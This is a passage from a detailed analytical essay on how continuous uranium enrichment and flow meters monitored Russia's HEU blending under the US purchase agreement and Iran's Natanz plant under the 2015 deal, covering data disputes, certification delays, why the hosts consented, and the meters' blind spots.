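The second disagreement was hard to avoid because the flow meter was imprecise. Novouralsk was due to blend 12 tonnes of HEU in 1999, and GAO gives the meter's specified error as 20 percent, or 2.4 tonnes. The Energy Department equates 51 tonnes with about 2,040 warheads, so 2.4 tonnes is enough for nearly 100. Under a rule that ignored any difference within the specification, the flow meter could have missed a large diversion, although the enrichment readings and the delivered cylinders might still have exposed it. But a rule that treated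 any difference above 5 percent as a discrepancy would have caused an argument at Seversk, where the meter on the blendstock pipe differed from the plant's figure by 8.8 percent.

The two governments had already dealt with one mismatch. In 1997 American monitors found that a cylinder of LEU shipped to the United States did not meet the agreement's requirements, and in October the State Department told the Russian ministry that it would not accept the cylinder. The buyer, by then a private company, paid for it in February 1999 under a separate commercial contract. Because the cylinder was removed from the agreement, nobody had to say publicly whether Russia had broken its promise.

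GAO completed its review in June 1999 with the data dispute unresolved. It expected the governments to sign a revised annex before the equipment went into routine use. In 2005 Uckan and colleagues wrote that the systems at Novouralsk and Zelenogorsk "are successfully providing HEU transparency data to the United States", and the 2002 training covered a form for removing data. The two sides must therefore have agreed on some way to remove it. Uckan and colleagues do not give the terms or mention a procedure for discrepancies. The governments may have agreed on such a procedure privately or continued to handle mismatches one at a time, as they had with the cylinder.

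### Readings that stayed at Natanz

The Iran deal kept the live readings at the site. In some other countries, according to *Inspections and Monitoring*, IAEA instruments send their readings straight to Vienna. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) describes electronic seals that would report directly to inspectors, so they would not have to visit each seal to check whether someone had broken it.

The IAEA could still get the figures under this restriction, because its inspectors had daily access to Natanz, where they could read the measurements and report what they learned. But the restriction prevented a live feed abroad, so the agency depended on having inspectors in the country. Iran could interrupt the flow of information by limiting their access, without touching the meter. Space Daily's *Agreement with Iran gives time to diplomacy* reports that in 2021 Iran refused to provide real-time footage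 from the agency's cameras and other surveillance equipment, and that the agency had to negotiate for access to its own devices.

Iran also had less say than Russia over which instruments were acceptable. Russia's own regulator certified the foreign equipment used there, while the Iran deal, according to SIPRI, called for technology that the IAEA itself had approved and certified. That made it easier for the IAEA to trust the instruments, but Iran had to rely more on the agency's good faith.

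Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Veil* criticizes the IAEA for publishing much less detail about Iran's centrifuges and their output of enriched uranium after the deal took effect, even though the agency was collecting more information than before. What a host could keep secret therefore depended on the agency's publication policy as well as on what the meters measured.

### How to show the host the data and still trust them

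The host wants to inspect anything that leaves its plant, and the monitoring party wants to be sure the host has not changed it. In Russia, the data left on paper forms. This satisfied the host much more than it did the Americans. The ministry could hold a form for up to two months. The monitors could detect a missing form from their inventory, but they could not detect an altered number unless someone had written down the original.

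The same problem arose before the meters had measured anything. The Americans tested the Zelenogorsk system for more than a month at Oak Ridge and shipped it in 32 crates. Staff from both countries checked the contents, and the Russian ministry then had 30 days for a security inspection. The Russians needed this time to check that the equipment contained only the agreed instruments. A hidden vibration sensor, for example, might have picked up the spin frequency of nearby centrifuges. But the Americans then needed assurance that the equipment was still trustworthy after 30 days in Russian hands. Uckan and colleagues report that the teams calibrated the system on site and took background readings with the pipes empty. Those steps would find a broken detector, but they might not find a carefully altered circuit.

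The United States relied mainly on physical protection. Sandia National Laboratories' *Highly Enriched Uranium Transparency Program* (2010) lists the tamper-indicating enclosures that Sandia designed for the monitoring system, along with the tags and seals that it supplied, tracked and examined forensically. Such an enclosure makes an opening hard to hide but does not prevent one. It protects the data only if someone later inspects the enclosure, which at Zelenogorsk and Seversk could be two months after the opening.

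Other monitoring systems add an electronic check. The International Monitoring System detects nuclear tests with a worldwide network of stations, often inside the countries it watches. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), a station's equipment sits in a locked vault or cabinet with a switch that trips when someone opens it, and the station reports whether the switch has tripped along with its measurements. Analysts also watch for sudden changes in a station's normal background and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network.

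The readings at the blending tee could be checked against one another in a similar way. Anyone forging them had to produce six consistent figures for enrichment and flow, and a plausible 20-minute pattern in the product pipe. The forged readings also had to agree with the plant's accounting forms and with the cylinders that arrived in America. In May 1999 the buyer began sending the Energy Department monthly reports on those cylinders, after GAO asked why the department received such reports only on request.

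A meter can also protect its records with digital signatures, using a secret key it holds to calculate a string of digits from each one. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the string belongs to the record, and changing a single digit of the reading makes the check fail. The host can read everything, because a signature does not hide the data as encryption would. Both sides can keep copies, so neither can later claim that the file contained different numbers. Uckan and colleagues do not mention signatures in their accounts of the Russian system, so the Americans may have relied on the enclosures instead.

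Signatures leave two weaknesses. The signing key sits in a box in the host's building, and a host that extracted it could sign false readings. The host is also at risk, because a signature looks like random digits and a dishonest designer could use it to smuggle out information. An ordinary reading could be used the same way. If a cabinet reported an HEU flow of 0.3912 grams per second with an error of 25 percent, the last two digits would be meaningless as a measurement, but a hidden program could use them to send 2,880 digits a day. Rounding the figure to 0.39 would prevent this without making the measurement less useful.

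During its 1997–1998 experiment at Portsmouth, the IAEA tried another way to hold an operator to its records. Plant staff entered process data in near real time into a "mailbox" computer inside an enclosure the agency had sealed. The operator still decided what to declare, but it could not change an entry after learning what the inspectors had measured.

The strictest way to limit disclosure is to reduce the output to a yes or a no, as Urenco wanted for CEMO. That works for detecting weapons uranium, but it fits the two agreements poorly. Russia had promised to blend a declared quantity, and a pass or fail result for enrichment does not show how much was blended.

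At Natanz a yes-or-no alarm would have needed careful settings. In the worked example for OLEM, each ten-minute reading of 3.5 percent gas had a random error of about 0.06 percentage points, and the ceiling was 0.17 points higher. If each reading could trigger the alarm, random error alone would set it off about once every three days. If the alarm used two-hour averages instead, false alarms from counting noise would practically disappear. But it would not sound if the plant moved from 3.5 to 3.65 percent, a change that an inspector with the actual figures would see.

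### What narrow readings still reveal

A meter that reports only the agreed quantities can still reveal others, because an analyst can combine its readings with each other and with outside information.

Flow is the simplest case. Uckan and colleagues specify a range of 0.10 to 1.0 grams of uranium-235 per second for the HEU pipe at Zelenogorsk. That corresponds to 3.5 to 35 tonnes of HEU a year, so anyone who adds up the readings can estimate the plant's annual throughput. The estimate would be rough, because a calibration error affects every reading in the same way and, unlike random errors, does not cancel out over a year. The Americans could get a better figure from the cylinders they received, and the contract had fixed the total in advance.

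The timing of the flow was less public. A record with a new entry every minute shows when a plant stopped and for how long, which a yearly delivery figure does not. Because each of the software's running averages covered several hours of data, an interruption of a few minutes would hardly have appeared, but a shutdown of a few days would have been obvious.

The readings also revealed the pressure in the pipe, which the monitor did not report. An analyst who knew the diameter of the HEU pipe at Seversk could use the gas law to calculate a pressure of 44 Torr from readings of 3.9 grams of uranium-235 per meter and 90 percent enrichment. Neither government seems to have minded, since Oak Ridge published the pressures of all three Seversk pipes.

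In an enrichment plant, similar reasoning can lead to the secrets that operators care about most. The work needed to separate uranium depends on the amounts and enrichments of the three streams:

SW = P × V(x_p) + W × V(x_w) − F × V(x_f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here P, W and F are the masses of product, tails and feed, and the x values are their enrichments. Making a kilogram of 3.5 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 4.3 separative work units if the tails contain 0.3 percent uranium-235. If the 5,060 centrifuges that Iran was allowed to use made 100 kilograms of such uranium a month, they would perform about 5,200 units of separative work a year, or just over one unit per machine. An outsider who knew the output and the number of machines could therefore estimate each machine's performance. If the tails contained 0.4 percent instead, the estimate would fall to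 about 0.86 units, so a meter on the tails header would make it considerably more precise.

The enrichment of the product does not reveal any of this by itself, because a small plant and a large one can both make 3.5 percent uranium. But OLEM also needs the pressure for its calculation, and the pressure drops at every cylinder change. A record of it therefore shows how often the plant fills a cylinder, which could reveal the plant's output without any flow meter. According to GAO, a product cylinder in the Russian trade holds about 1.5 tonnes of LEU. If a header showed one change every four days, and the plant filled one such cylinder at a time, the header would be carrying about 137 tonnes of uranium a year. At 4.3 separative work units per kilogram, that is about 590,000 units a year, which is the capacity of the cascades feeding the header.

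Operators can reduce this leak by letting only the calculated enrichment out of the cabinet, but the IAEA then lacks the data to explain odd results. In simulations by Smith and colleagues, a cylinder parked beside the detector and a growing deposit each made the enrichment appear to change. An analyst could work out the cause from the raw counts and the pressure record, but might wrongly accuse the plant of cheating if given only the final figure.

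### Did the designers set out to hide anything?

Operators considered CEMO's gas density and pressure readings confidential, and Bukharin expected Russia to guard flow data at an ordinary enrichment plant as closely. Russia classified the shapes of its weapon parts, so the Energy Department suggested covering them while Americans watched workers cut them up at Mayak, the plant at Ozersk. The plant was interested in a demonstration, but the ministry had not approved one when GAO reported.

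There is direct evidence that limiting disclosure was part of CEMO's purpose, since Urenco's own staff wanted a yes-or-no result. The evidence for the Russian blending monitors is much weaker. Mastal and colleagues describe the original requirement as a system that the teams could install on the existing pipes without cutting into them. That requirement concerned the plant's hardware, not secrecy. The features that hid information had technical explanations. The flow monitor's 300 keV cutoff removed part of the radiation that could identify other isotopes, but the engineers had chosen it to exclude the 186 keV gamma rays. Averaging blurred the timing, but its purpose was to reduce random noise.

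The blending monitors also gave the Americans more information than they had before, since continuous readings replaced the occasional samples at Novouralsk. Russia seems to have protected itself mainly through the location of the meters, the security inspection of the equipment and the rules for taking data away. The engineers' papers may omit a secrecy requirement, however, because the governments negotiated the annexes in private and GAO wrote a classified version of its report.

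OLEM falls between the two. It sits after the pumps, where measurement was easier and operators were less secretive about the pressure. The IAEA describes the Natanz monitor as calculating enrichment from measurements of both uranium-235 and total uranium, so the instrument had to handle more than the one figure that Iran's ceiling required. Smith and colleagues left the reporting period to negotiations with the operators, which suggests that the designers expected disclosure to be limited by an agreement about the data rather than by the detector.

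## How Russia and Iran came to accept the meters

Even a meter that discloses very little may need the host's permission to be installed. In October 1996, Russia agreed to continuous American monitoring of its uranium blending. The first system started running in February 1999 and the last in February 2005. Iran had a monitor at Natanz six months after it concluded the nuclear deal. Both countries accepted narrow meters, so narrowness cannot explain why Russia took so much longer than Iran, and it may not explain why either country agreed.

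### What the 100 million dollars bought

The Americans had given up much of their bargaining power before they asked Russia for continuous monitoring. LEU shipments began in June 1995, but US monitors did not enter a Russian plant until February 1996. GAO reports that the US government chose this deliberately, to get some of the weapons uranium diluted and out of Russia quickly while the two sides worked out the details of monitoring. As a result, about a third of the LEU that Russia delivered through 1998 had left before the monitoring measures were in place at the plant that made it. Russia was earning money from uranium that no American had watched it dilute, so the Americans had to offer something new in return for more access.

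In October 1996 the Russian atomic energy ministry agreed to a list of stronger measures "in return for" a new offer of 100 million dollars in early cash, which the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) paid that December. The list included the continuous monitors. It also let the Americans use portable detectors, enter the rooms where weapon parts arrived in sealed containers, watch workers cut the parts into chips, and visit the areas where the plants purified the oxide.

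The payment was an advance that the Americans would deduct from what they owed for later deliveries, so Russia got the money sooner but earned nothing extra. The sum was still large for the ministry. According to *Energy from Bombs*, by the State Department adviser Timbie (2004), the first year's price was $82.10 per separative work unit, and 915 tonnes of LEU contained about 5.5 million units. On those figures, the 371 tonnes that Russia delivered in 1996 brought in about $183 million for the enrichment work, and the advance was worth more than half of that.

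The United States had used this kind of advance before. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia for dismantling, but wanted compensation for the uranium inside them. According to Timbie, the United States advanced Russia $160 million to pay for shipments of reactor fuel to Ukraine, then recovered the money through deliveries of low-enriched uranium.

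In November 1996, between Russia's consent and the payment of the advance, USEC and the Russian export company Techsnabexport made a larger commercial commitment by fixing prices and quantities for the next five years. The contract covered LEU made from 132 tonnes of HEU, with enrichment work worth about 2 billion dollars at the first year's price. Neither GAO nor Timbie describes the contract as conditional on the meters. But the ministry controlled Techsnabexport, so the officials who accepted the monitoring list in October secured five years of sales within weeks.

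### Certifying the first system

According to Mastal and colleagues, the December 1996 annex for the Novouralsk plant required the monitoring equipment to meet all applicable Russian regulations, committed the United States to paying for the certificates, and left the plant's own costs to a separate agreement. The most important of the Russian regulations had not yet been written. In June 1997, the Russian nuclear regulator, Gosatomnadzor, issued a new rule on foreign equipment in nuclear plants, which then governed the whole process.

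The new rule required a review of the equipment's safety and its effect on plant operations, followed by an independent check of that review. To prepare the documents, Novouralsk hired a state center that tests measuring equipment. The Americans supplied certified engineering drawings, manuals and a certificate on radiation. Changes to the plant's piping needed a separate certificate.

Mastal and colleagues also date a demonstration at the enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky, to June 1997. The year may be wrong, because the published readings from the Paducah test loop come from 1998 and another account dates the Russian visit to June 1998. The Russian visitors came from the ministry, the Novouralsk plant, the regulator and VNIITF, a nuclear weapons design institute. The Americans explained how the system worked, and the Novouralsk staff practiced installing it. The two sides also discussed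 how Russia would certify the equipment and how the plant would oversee the work.

The Russians received training at Paducah, where the Americans had to meet the requirements of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and obtain a certificate from the plant's own review committee to run the demonstration. The Russian side accepted those approvals toward its own certificate in place of the acceptance tests that its regulations normally required, so the engineers did not have to repeat the tests in Novouralsk.

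The rest of the process consisted mostly of documents:

1. The testing center wrote a list of safety and operating requirements. The ministry and the plant approved it in May 1998.
2. The center then judged the planned installation against those requirements and wrote up the results as specifications. The ministry and the plant approved these in November 1998.
3. A Russian design institute for energy technology reviewed both documents independently.
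4. Gosatomnadzor gave its final approval, also in November 1998, on condition that a joint Acceptance Committee inspect the installation.

The Energy Department and the plant held monthly conference calls to keep this moving, and more frequent ones as the installation approached.

Installation began on 11 January 1999. After the equipment was on the pipes, the Acceptance Committee inspected it and allowed the engineers to load the radioactive sources and start the gas flowing. According to Timbie, Russia supplied the sources, so it knew exactly what was irradiating its uranium. The committee then watched the calibration and checked that the monitors had not disturbed production. It signed its letter of acceptance on 2 February, 22 days after the work began, while the consent and paperwork beforehand had taken more than two years.

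Three of the plant's engineers helped write the certification paper, which calls the effort a success that depended on both countries' staff. That is some evidence of good working relations at Novouralsk, though all the authors had a stake in the project.

The letter certified that the equipment was fit to operate but did not settle the dispute over the data. GAO also reports that in tests the equipment measured enrichment accurately but needed adjusting to measure the amount of LEU properly. GAO found that the system was therefore not in routine use that summer, although Uckan and colleagues say it began operating in February 1999.

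### "Pilot test" or right of installation

In September 1998, two months before the final approval, a ministry official told GAO that he considered the Novouralsk installation a pilot test and that there were no specific plans to put the equipment in the other two blending plants. The US Energy Department disagreed. In its view, Russia had already granted the right in October 1996, before receiving the advance, to install the monitors at Novouralsk, Zelenogorsk and any future blending plant.

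The American reading eventually proved right, but the ministry controlled the timing. The Energy Department planned to install the second system at Zelenogorsk by the end of September 1999 and was holding the equipment until the ministry approved it. The system began operating there in March 2003, about three and a half years late. Department officials had expected the ministry to insist on renegotiating the annex for each plant. A joint committee negotiated these annexes, which set out the Americans' rights at each plant and numbered 16 by 1998. Every revision gave Russia another chance to delay or to ask for something.

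The work at Seversk took nine months from training to acceptance, compared with about a year at Zelenogorsk. Seversk staff trained at Oak Ridge from 17 to 21 May 2004. The Americans tested the full system for more than a month, then packed it into 37 crates and shipped it in June. In September the two sides checked the contents together, and the Russian atomic energy agency, which had replaced the ministry, completed the same 30-day security inspection it had required for Zelenogorsk. Workers installed the hardware in October. In February 2005 the teams calibrated the system and got approval from a Russian certification commission.

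By then Russia had blended roughly 230 of the 500 tonnes, if deliveries kept to the 30 tonnes a year that Timbie reports from 1999 onward. Some of that passed through meters at the first two plants, but the purchases had gone ahead from the start without complete monitoring.

### Why Russia agreed

Several conditions that might have made the meters acceptable were in place before October 1996. The 1994 protocol already restricted what the Americans could measure, and annexes of April 1996 gave Russia monitoring rights in American plants. Americans had been visiting Novouralsk since February and had opened a permanent office there in August. The money was new that autumn, and GAO describes Russia's acceptance as an exchange for it. Timbie, who worked for the U.S. government, which made the offer, writes that the United States had used the purchase as leverage for several goals, including transparency.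 He also thought the tactic risky, because it tied the uranium purchase to other disputes.

The ministry, which approved or refused the monitors, also had a direct financial interest in the sale because it owned the seller. Alimov (2001), citing the newspaper *Vedomosti*, reported that Russia's 2001 budget contained a single special-purpose fund, which belonged to the ministry and drew on the uranium sale. Many governments separate the body that guards a secret from the body that would profit by opening it to foreigners, but in Russia the ministry largely filled both roles.

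The sale was profitable, too. Timbie estimates that the blendstock for 30 tonnes of HEU took about 4 million units of separative work a year. At 20 dollars a unit, which Bukharin gives as a possible figure, that work would have cost Russia about 80 million dollars. The Americans paid about 450 million dollars a year for the enrichment in the finished LEU. Pavlov and Rybachenkov, the two former Russian officials, put Russia's total revenue from the agreement at up to 17 billion dollars. They say that in 1999, a year after Russia's financial crisis, the agreement supplied almost 3 percent of the federal government's income.

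American trade law made the monitoring valuable to the seller as well as the buyer. In 1992 the US Commerce Department found that Russia was selling uranium below fair value and set duties of 116 percent, which in effect closed the American market. A later agreement exempted the enrichment work in uranium derived from weapons. When USEC and Techsnabexport agreed in 2000 that USEC would also buy a little ordinary Russian LEU, less than 5 percent of the total, American officials objected. They had changed the trade rules and accepted the loss of American jobs because the uranium came from weapons. A Russian official could see that meters showing HEU in the blend helped keep the market open, but no source records a Russian official making that argument.

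The payment explains why Russia agreed to the meters better than it explains what Russia did afterward. Russia had the 100 million dollars in December 1996 but no working meter until February 1999. In a February 1998 memo, the Energy Department reported that Russia had implemented 95 percent of the measures linked to the payment, although none of the plants had a continuous monitor yet. Once the department had paid and counted most of the measures as done, the payment itself gave the ministry little reason to hurry with the rest.

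Later payment disputes did not stop the certification either. When Russia suspended deliveries in August 1998, it was still unpaid for the natural uranium component, about a third of the LEU's value. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Fletcher Newton* (2026), the interviewer, a former US official, called trade in this component one of the hardest parts of the deal. Yet Russia approved, installed and accepted the Novouralsk monitors during the suspension. The ministry may have kept the two matters separate. It may also have wanted to look cooperative, since the package that ended the dispute in March 1999 included $325 million from Congress to buy the natural uranium left over from 1997 and 1998.

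### Did it matter that the meters were narrow?

The October 1996 list allows a rough test of whether Russia accepted narrow instruments more easily than people. Most of the other items gave Americans broader access than the meters did, letting visitors see storage rooms and chemical workshops and point detectors at containers. Americans began using most of these stronger measures in 1997, and the meters came last, which suggests that narrowness was not decisive. The comparison is imperfect, because a monitor with radioactive sources needs a certificate and a visitor does not. But GAO gives Russian worries about the data as one reason for the delay, and a host may be more troubled by an instrument that records every minute than by a visitor who comes six times a year.

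Russia did keep refusing one kind of access. The October list included watching workers cut up weapon parts, but the ministry had still not permitted this in 1999 because the shapes of the parts were classified. In March 1998 the US energy secretary asked for access to the dismantling of the warheads, and that September ministry officials told GAO that such access would have to be part of other arms control agreements. These were the same officials dealing with the same buyer, and the money on offer had not changed their position. The meters avoided the problem because a gas has no shape and the instruments did not report the rest of its isotopic composition.

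Russia would probably not have accepted a meter that exposed classified information, at least not without a treaty. But there is little evidence that it accepted the meters because they reported only enrichment and flow. The United States never offered Russia a broader instrument on the same terms, so nobody can say whether Russia would have refused one.

American accounts give other reasons for the simple design. Timbie says the equipment went on the outside of the pipes to avoid disrupting Russian operations. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) explains that the equipment had to be simple and reliable because it ran continuously in plants that US monitors could rarely enter, and modular so that they could repair it quickly. A simple device may also be easier for a host to inspect, but the laboratory does not mention this.

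Russia might have accepted meters to get rid of visitors. Pavlov and Rybachenkov write that remote monitoring eliminated the need for regular visits, but Livermore's account contradicts them. Its staff were still making several trips to Russia a year in 2013, and American monitors had been taking 2,500 to 3,000 measurements a year with portable detectors since 1997. The meters reduced American visits to the blending point at Novouralsk under the 1996 annex but did not end the American presence in the closed cities.

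### Reciprocity, cost, control and familiarity

The right of both countries to send inspectors fit a Russian concern about being treated as an equal. Pavlov and Rybachenkov stress that the uranium deal was "a mutually advantageous commercial deal", unlike the American aid program for dismantling Soviet weapons, in which the United States was the donor and Russia the recipient. But Russia used its rights sparingly. Ministry officials visited American plants seven times from 1996 through 1998, while Americans visited Russian plants 50 times between February 1996 and March 1999, not counting the permanent office. Pavlov and Rybachenkov do not mention the Russian monitoring. Reciprocity may have made the American presence easier to defend in Russia, but it probably did not persuade the ministry to accept the meters.

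The United States also paid nearly all the costs of the monitoring. The Energy Department spent about 44 million dollars from 1994 through 1998, about 35 percent of it on the visits and the Novouralsk office, and planned to spend another 45 million over the next three years. American funding removed an obvious objection, because a cash-starved plant would hardly have paid for its own surveillance. But covering a host's costs leaves it no better off than before, so the funding alone is a poor explanation for consent.

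Russia's control over certification probably made it easier to promise to accept the monitors. An official who agreed to them in 1996 knew that Russian agencies would inspect the equipment and approve each step, and that he could change his mind along the way. That control also helps explain the delay, and GAO lists the licensing requirements among the causes. The Americans had to accept this control to get the meters into Russian plants, and it seems to have been a greater burden than they expected.

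The influence of the resident monitors at Novouralsk is the hardest factor to judge. Two to four Americans staffed the office at a time, on two-month rotations, and 55 people had served there by March 1999. The first meters went to Novouralsk, where Americans were present daily, which suggests that familiarity helped. But the plant had also been the first to make LEU for the deal, in 1995, and it did a large share of the blending, which were reasons enough to start there. Zelenogorsk and Seversk later accepted meters without a resident office. Two and a half years of daily contact had not settled the argument over the data.

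Russian opponents of the deal paid little attention to the meters. In 1999 a committee of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, held a hearing on withdrawing from the agreement. Its nationalist chairman complained that the price was far too low and that Russia was giving away its strategic reserve. Rybachenkov, who spoke for the Foreign Ministry, replied that Russia would still have about 700 tonnes of HEU by Western estimates and that the nuclear industry needed the money. The Duma rejected withdrawal. In Rybachenkov's account, nobody objected to American instruments in closed cities. That fits the view that the meters measured too little to alarm anyone, but perhaps few members knew they existed.

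### Why Iran agreed

Iran accepted the meters much faster than Russia did. The IAEA was already developing its online monitor when Iran concluded the deal on 14 July 2015. The agency installed the monitor at Natanz in preparation for Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, when it confirmed that Iran had completed the steps it had promised. The United States and the European Union lifted nuclear-related sanctions that day.

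| Plant | Host's consent | Meter in operation | Months between | What the host received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novouralsk | October 1996 | February 1999 | 28 | Advance payment in December 1996 |
| Zelenogorsk | October 1996 | March 2003 | 77 | Same advance |
| Seversk | October 1996 | February 2005 | 100 | Same advance |
| Natanz | July 2015 | January 2016 | 6 | Sanctions relief in January 2016 |

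Russia got its advance payment long before the meters were running, whereas Iran got sanctions relief only after the IAEA had finished checking. It is unclear whether a late monitor alone would have delayed the relief, but Iran had strong reason to avoid the risk. This order of events probably explains part of the difference in speed. The IAEA's monitor was also close to ready in 2015 and contained no radioactive source, whereas much of the certification at Novouralsk had concerned the neutron sources and the radiation around them. At Natanz the agency used its own approved equipment, so it did not have to wait for a host regulator to write rules and review documents.

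The IAEA's announcement does not explain why Iran agreed to the monitor. It describes how the monitor would benefit the agency, which would get results sooner and take fewer samples. Sanctions relief is the best explanation for why Iran accepted the package as a whole, because relief was what the other side gave in return for a long list of restrictions. But the terms of the agreement do not show what Iran thought of this particular device.

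A neutral operator was probably also necessary. The IAEA was not a party to the deal, and its inspectors had been taking samples at Natanz for years. Iran seems very unlikely to have accepted a permanent office of American monitors like the one at Novouralsk. But the IAEA was just as neutral before 2015, when Iran had no continuous monitor, though the agency did not yet have a finished version of this monitor to offer. Even so, neutrality seems to have mattered more for who could run the meter than for whether Iran would accept it.

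Iran was the first country to accept the monitor. The IAEA planned to install it in other countries too, which would have let Iranian officials present it as a future standard instead of a penalty, but no source shows that this plan influenced the negotiations.

The meter's narrowness is the weakest explanation for Iran's acceptance. The Stanley Center (2019), an American policy institute, notes that the deal extended Iran's nuclear accounting back to earlier stages, with IAEA monitoring or safeguards on uranium mining, concentration and conversion. Inspectors also had daily access to Natanz. Since Iran had agreed to all this, it was not choosing the meter to keep inspectors out. It may have cared more about keeping the live readings at the site.

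Later events also suggest that Iran accepted the monitor because of sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and in 2021 Iran began restricting the IAEA's access to the agency's own surveillance equipment, even though the agency was as neutral as before and its monitor measured no more than it had in 2016.

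## What the meters could not show, and how monitoring ended

Russia accepted meters on its pipes in return for money, and Iran accepted them at Natanz in return for sanctions relief, but the meters could confirm only part of what the two countries had promised. Seals, paperwork and inspectors had to cover the rest. The Russian monitoring ran until Russia had diluted the last of the 500 tonnes. Iran had the monitor at Natanz taken down after less than six and a half years, more than eight years before the agreed period ended.

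### Questions the Russian meters left open

According to GAO, the purchase was meant to cut the number of Russian warheads and to shrink Russia's stock of weapons-grade uranium. The meters helped only with the second goal. Officials from the State Department and Lawrence Livermore told GAO that the equipment could not show whether the HEU in the pipe had come from a weapon, and not all Russian HEU had. Some had gone into fuel for submarines and research reactors. The readings would have been the same if a plant had blended HEU from a reserve while the warheads stayed in service.

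The evidence of weapons origin came from earlier in the process. From 1997, American monitors could see the sealed containers of weapon parts and, later, the metal chips cut from them, but not the dismantling or the cutting. Officials told GAO that with limited access at each plant, they could not follow the HEU through the whole process. GAO put its judgment on the warheads in the classified version of its report.

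The meters measured only the HEU that left Russia's stock. The American government estimated that Russia had 1,270 tonnes of HEU at the end of 1994, so the deal would remove about 40 percent. Analysts believed that Russia had stopped making HEU for weapons in 1988. If it had started again, even in a cascade hall next door, a meter at the tee would not have detected it.

The early deliveries are the largest gap in the record. Of the 1,487 tonnes of LEU that reached the United States from 1995 through 1998, 496 tonnes left Russia before any transparency measures applied to them. Russia made those 496 tonnes from about 17 tonnes of HEU, or some 680 warheads at the Energy Department's conversion rate. They included all 186 tonnes delivered in 1995, which came from Novouralsk before the two governments signed an annex for that plant. The Mayak plant worked on uranium for the deal from 1997 but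 had no annex until February 1998.

Measuring the enrichment of the delivered LEU could not show where the uranium came from, but traces of plutonium in some early shipments gave a faint clue. Most of the uranium that the Soviet Union turned into HEU had reportedly been through plutonium-production reactors. The traces therefore fit old military material better than LEU made from freshly mined uranium, though they do not prove that any of it came from a warhead. In 1996 Russia began purifying the HEU to meet American fuel standards, which would have removed these traces.

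### What a 20 percent error means at one plant

The dispute over the data showed that a 20 percent error in the flow reading at Novouralsk could hide up to 2.4 tonnes of HEU in 1999, when the plant was due to blend 12 tonnes. How much that mattered depended on what else the Americans could count.

Each tonne of HEU had yielded about 29 tonnes of LEU, so 12 tonnes should make about 350 tonnes of LEU, enough to fill about 233 cylinders at 1.5 tonnes each. If the plant blended only 9.6 tonnes and delivered what it made, the buyer would notice that 47 cylinders were missing.

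However, an operator who wanted to keep 2.4 tonnes of HEU could have done better by making the missing 70 tonnes of LEU in his centrifuges and delivering all 233 cylinders. The table shows what each check would find in the two cases.

| Check | 9.6 t of HEU blended, 280 t of LEU delivered | 9.6 t of HEU blended, 350 t of LEU delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinders received | 47 missing | Correct number |
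| Enrichment at the tee | Normal | Normal |
| Flow at the tee | 20% low, within the specified error | 20% low, within the specified error |
| HEU containers | 2.4 t not used | 2.4 t not used |

Only the containers would reveal the substitution. At Novouralsk the Americans could put tags and seals on HEU containers and some of the equipment, and they could collect the plant's records of how much HEU and LEU it was blending. If the American seal on a container was intact, the HEU inside had not gone into the pipe. But the plant supplied the weights, so an operator with convincing false records might still have hidden the substitution.

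The real gap was probably smaller than 2.4 tonnes. If the Novouralsk meter had matched the plant's figure to within 1.5 percent, as the later Seversk meter did on its HEU pipe, the difference would have been about 180 kilograms, still enough for seven warheads. The other 18 tonnes due in 1999 were to pass through plants with no American meter. Livermore officials told GAO that they had high confidence that the HEU was weapons-grade when monitors were present, but monitors were absent from those plants for most of the year.

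### The rejected cylinder

The meters played no part in finding the one publicly known case of LEU that broke the rules, the cylinder that the State Department refused in October 1997, because the first meter started more than a year later. GAO does not explain how the American monitors found the cylinder or what was wrong with it. It mentions an unverified press account from April 1998 that American officials were unsure whether the LEU had come from warheads.

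A working meter would probably have missed a single bad cylinder. One cylinder of LEU corresponds to about 51 kilograms of HEU, or two warheads, which is 0.4 percent of what Novouralsk was due to blend in 1999. A flow meter with an error of 20 percent cannot register a difference that small, and if workers had filled the cylinder from another pipe, the readings at the tee would still have been correct. Checks on individual cylinders were better suited to this problem. They found one bad cylinder among the roughly 1,000 delivered by the end of 1998, though nobody can tell how many others they missed.

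### A meter on a declared pipe

The monitor at Natanz had a similar but more serious blind spot. It measured only the header pipe it was attached to, and the Iran deal depended on there being no enrichment anywhere else. The IAEA identified man-made uranium particles at three locations that Iran had never declared, including Turquzabad and Varamin, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). Inspectors find such particles by taking samples, so they have to know where to go and be allowed in.

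The monitor also missed production at plants that Iran had declared. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), one of many reports with this title, lists where each grade of uranium was made. The main plant at Natanz, which had the monitor, made uranium of up to 5 percent. From January 2021 Iran also enriched uranium to 20 percent, largely at Fordow, a separate site, and from that April to 60 percent, in a pilot plant elsewhere at Natanz. So the uranium closest to weapons grade never passed the detector. The deal had barred all enrichment at Fordow, which may be why nobody had put a monitor there.

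Inspections and sampling revealed what happened at Fordow. E3's *Safeguards agreement with Iran*, a statement by Britain, France and Germany, describes an unannounced inspection that uncovered changes to how Iran had connected its centrifuges, and mentions particles enriched to 83.7 percent. Iran attributed the particles to fluctuations in the process, an explanation the International Atomic Energy Agency found "not inconsistent" with its data, according to Associated Press' *International Atomic Energy Agency Reports Seen by AP Say Iran Resolves 2* (2023).

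The agency then put enrichment monitors at Fordow and the pilot plant. Nuclear Engineering International quotes its director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying they were the first at either plant and would help detect variations in enrichment more quickly. Faster detection is a fair description of what a continuous meter adds to sampling.

An enrichment meter also does not count centrifuges. *Iran's Centrifuges* (Iran Watch, 2025) puts the number at Iran's three declared enrichment plants in late May 2025 at nearly 22,000, compared with the 5,060 that the deal allowed Iran to use. This is not a count of every centrifuge in Iran, because Iran had not let the agency monitor their manufacture since early 2021. Iran Watch calls the resulting danger "sneakout", in which a country makes weapons uranium at a secret site instead of racing to make it at a known one.

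### From the first breach to the removal of the monitor

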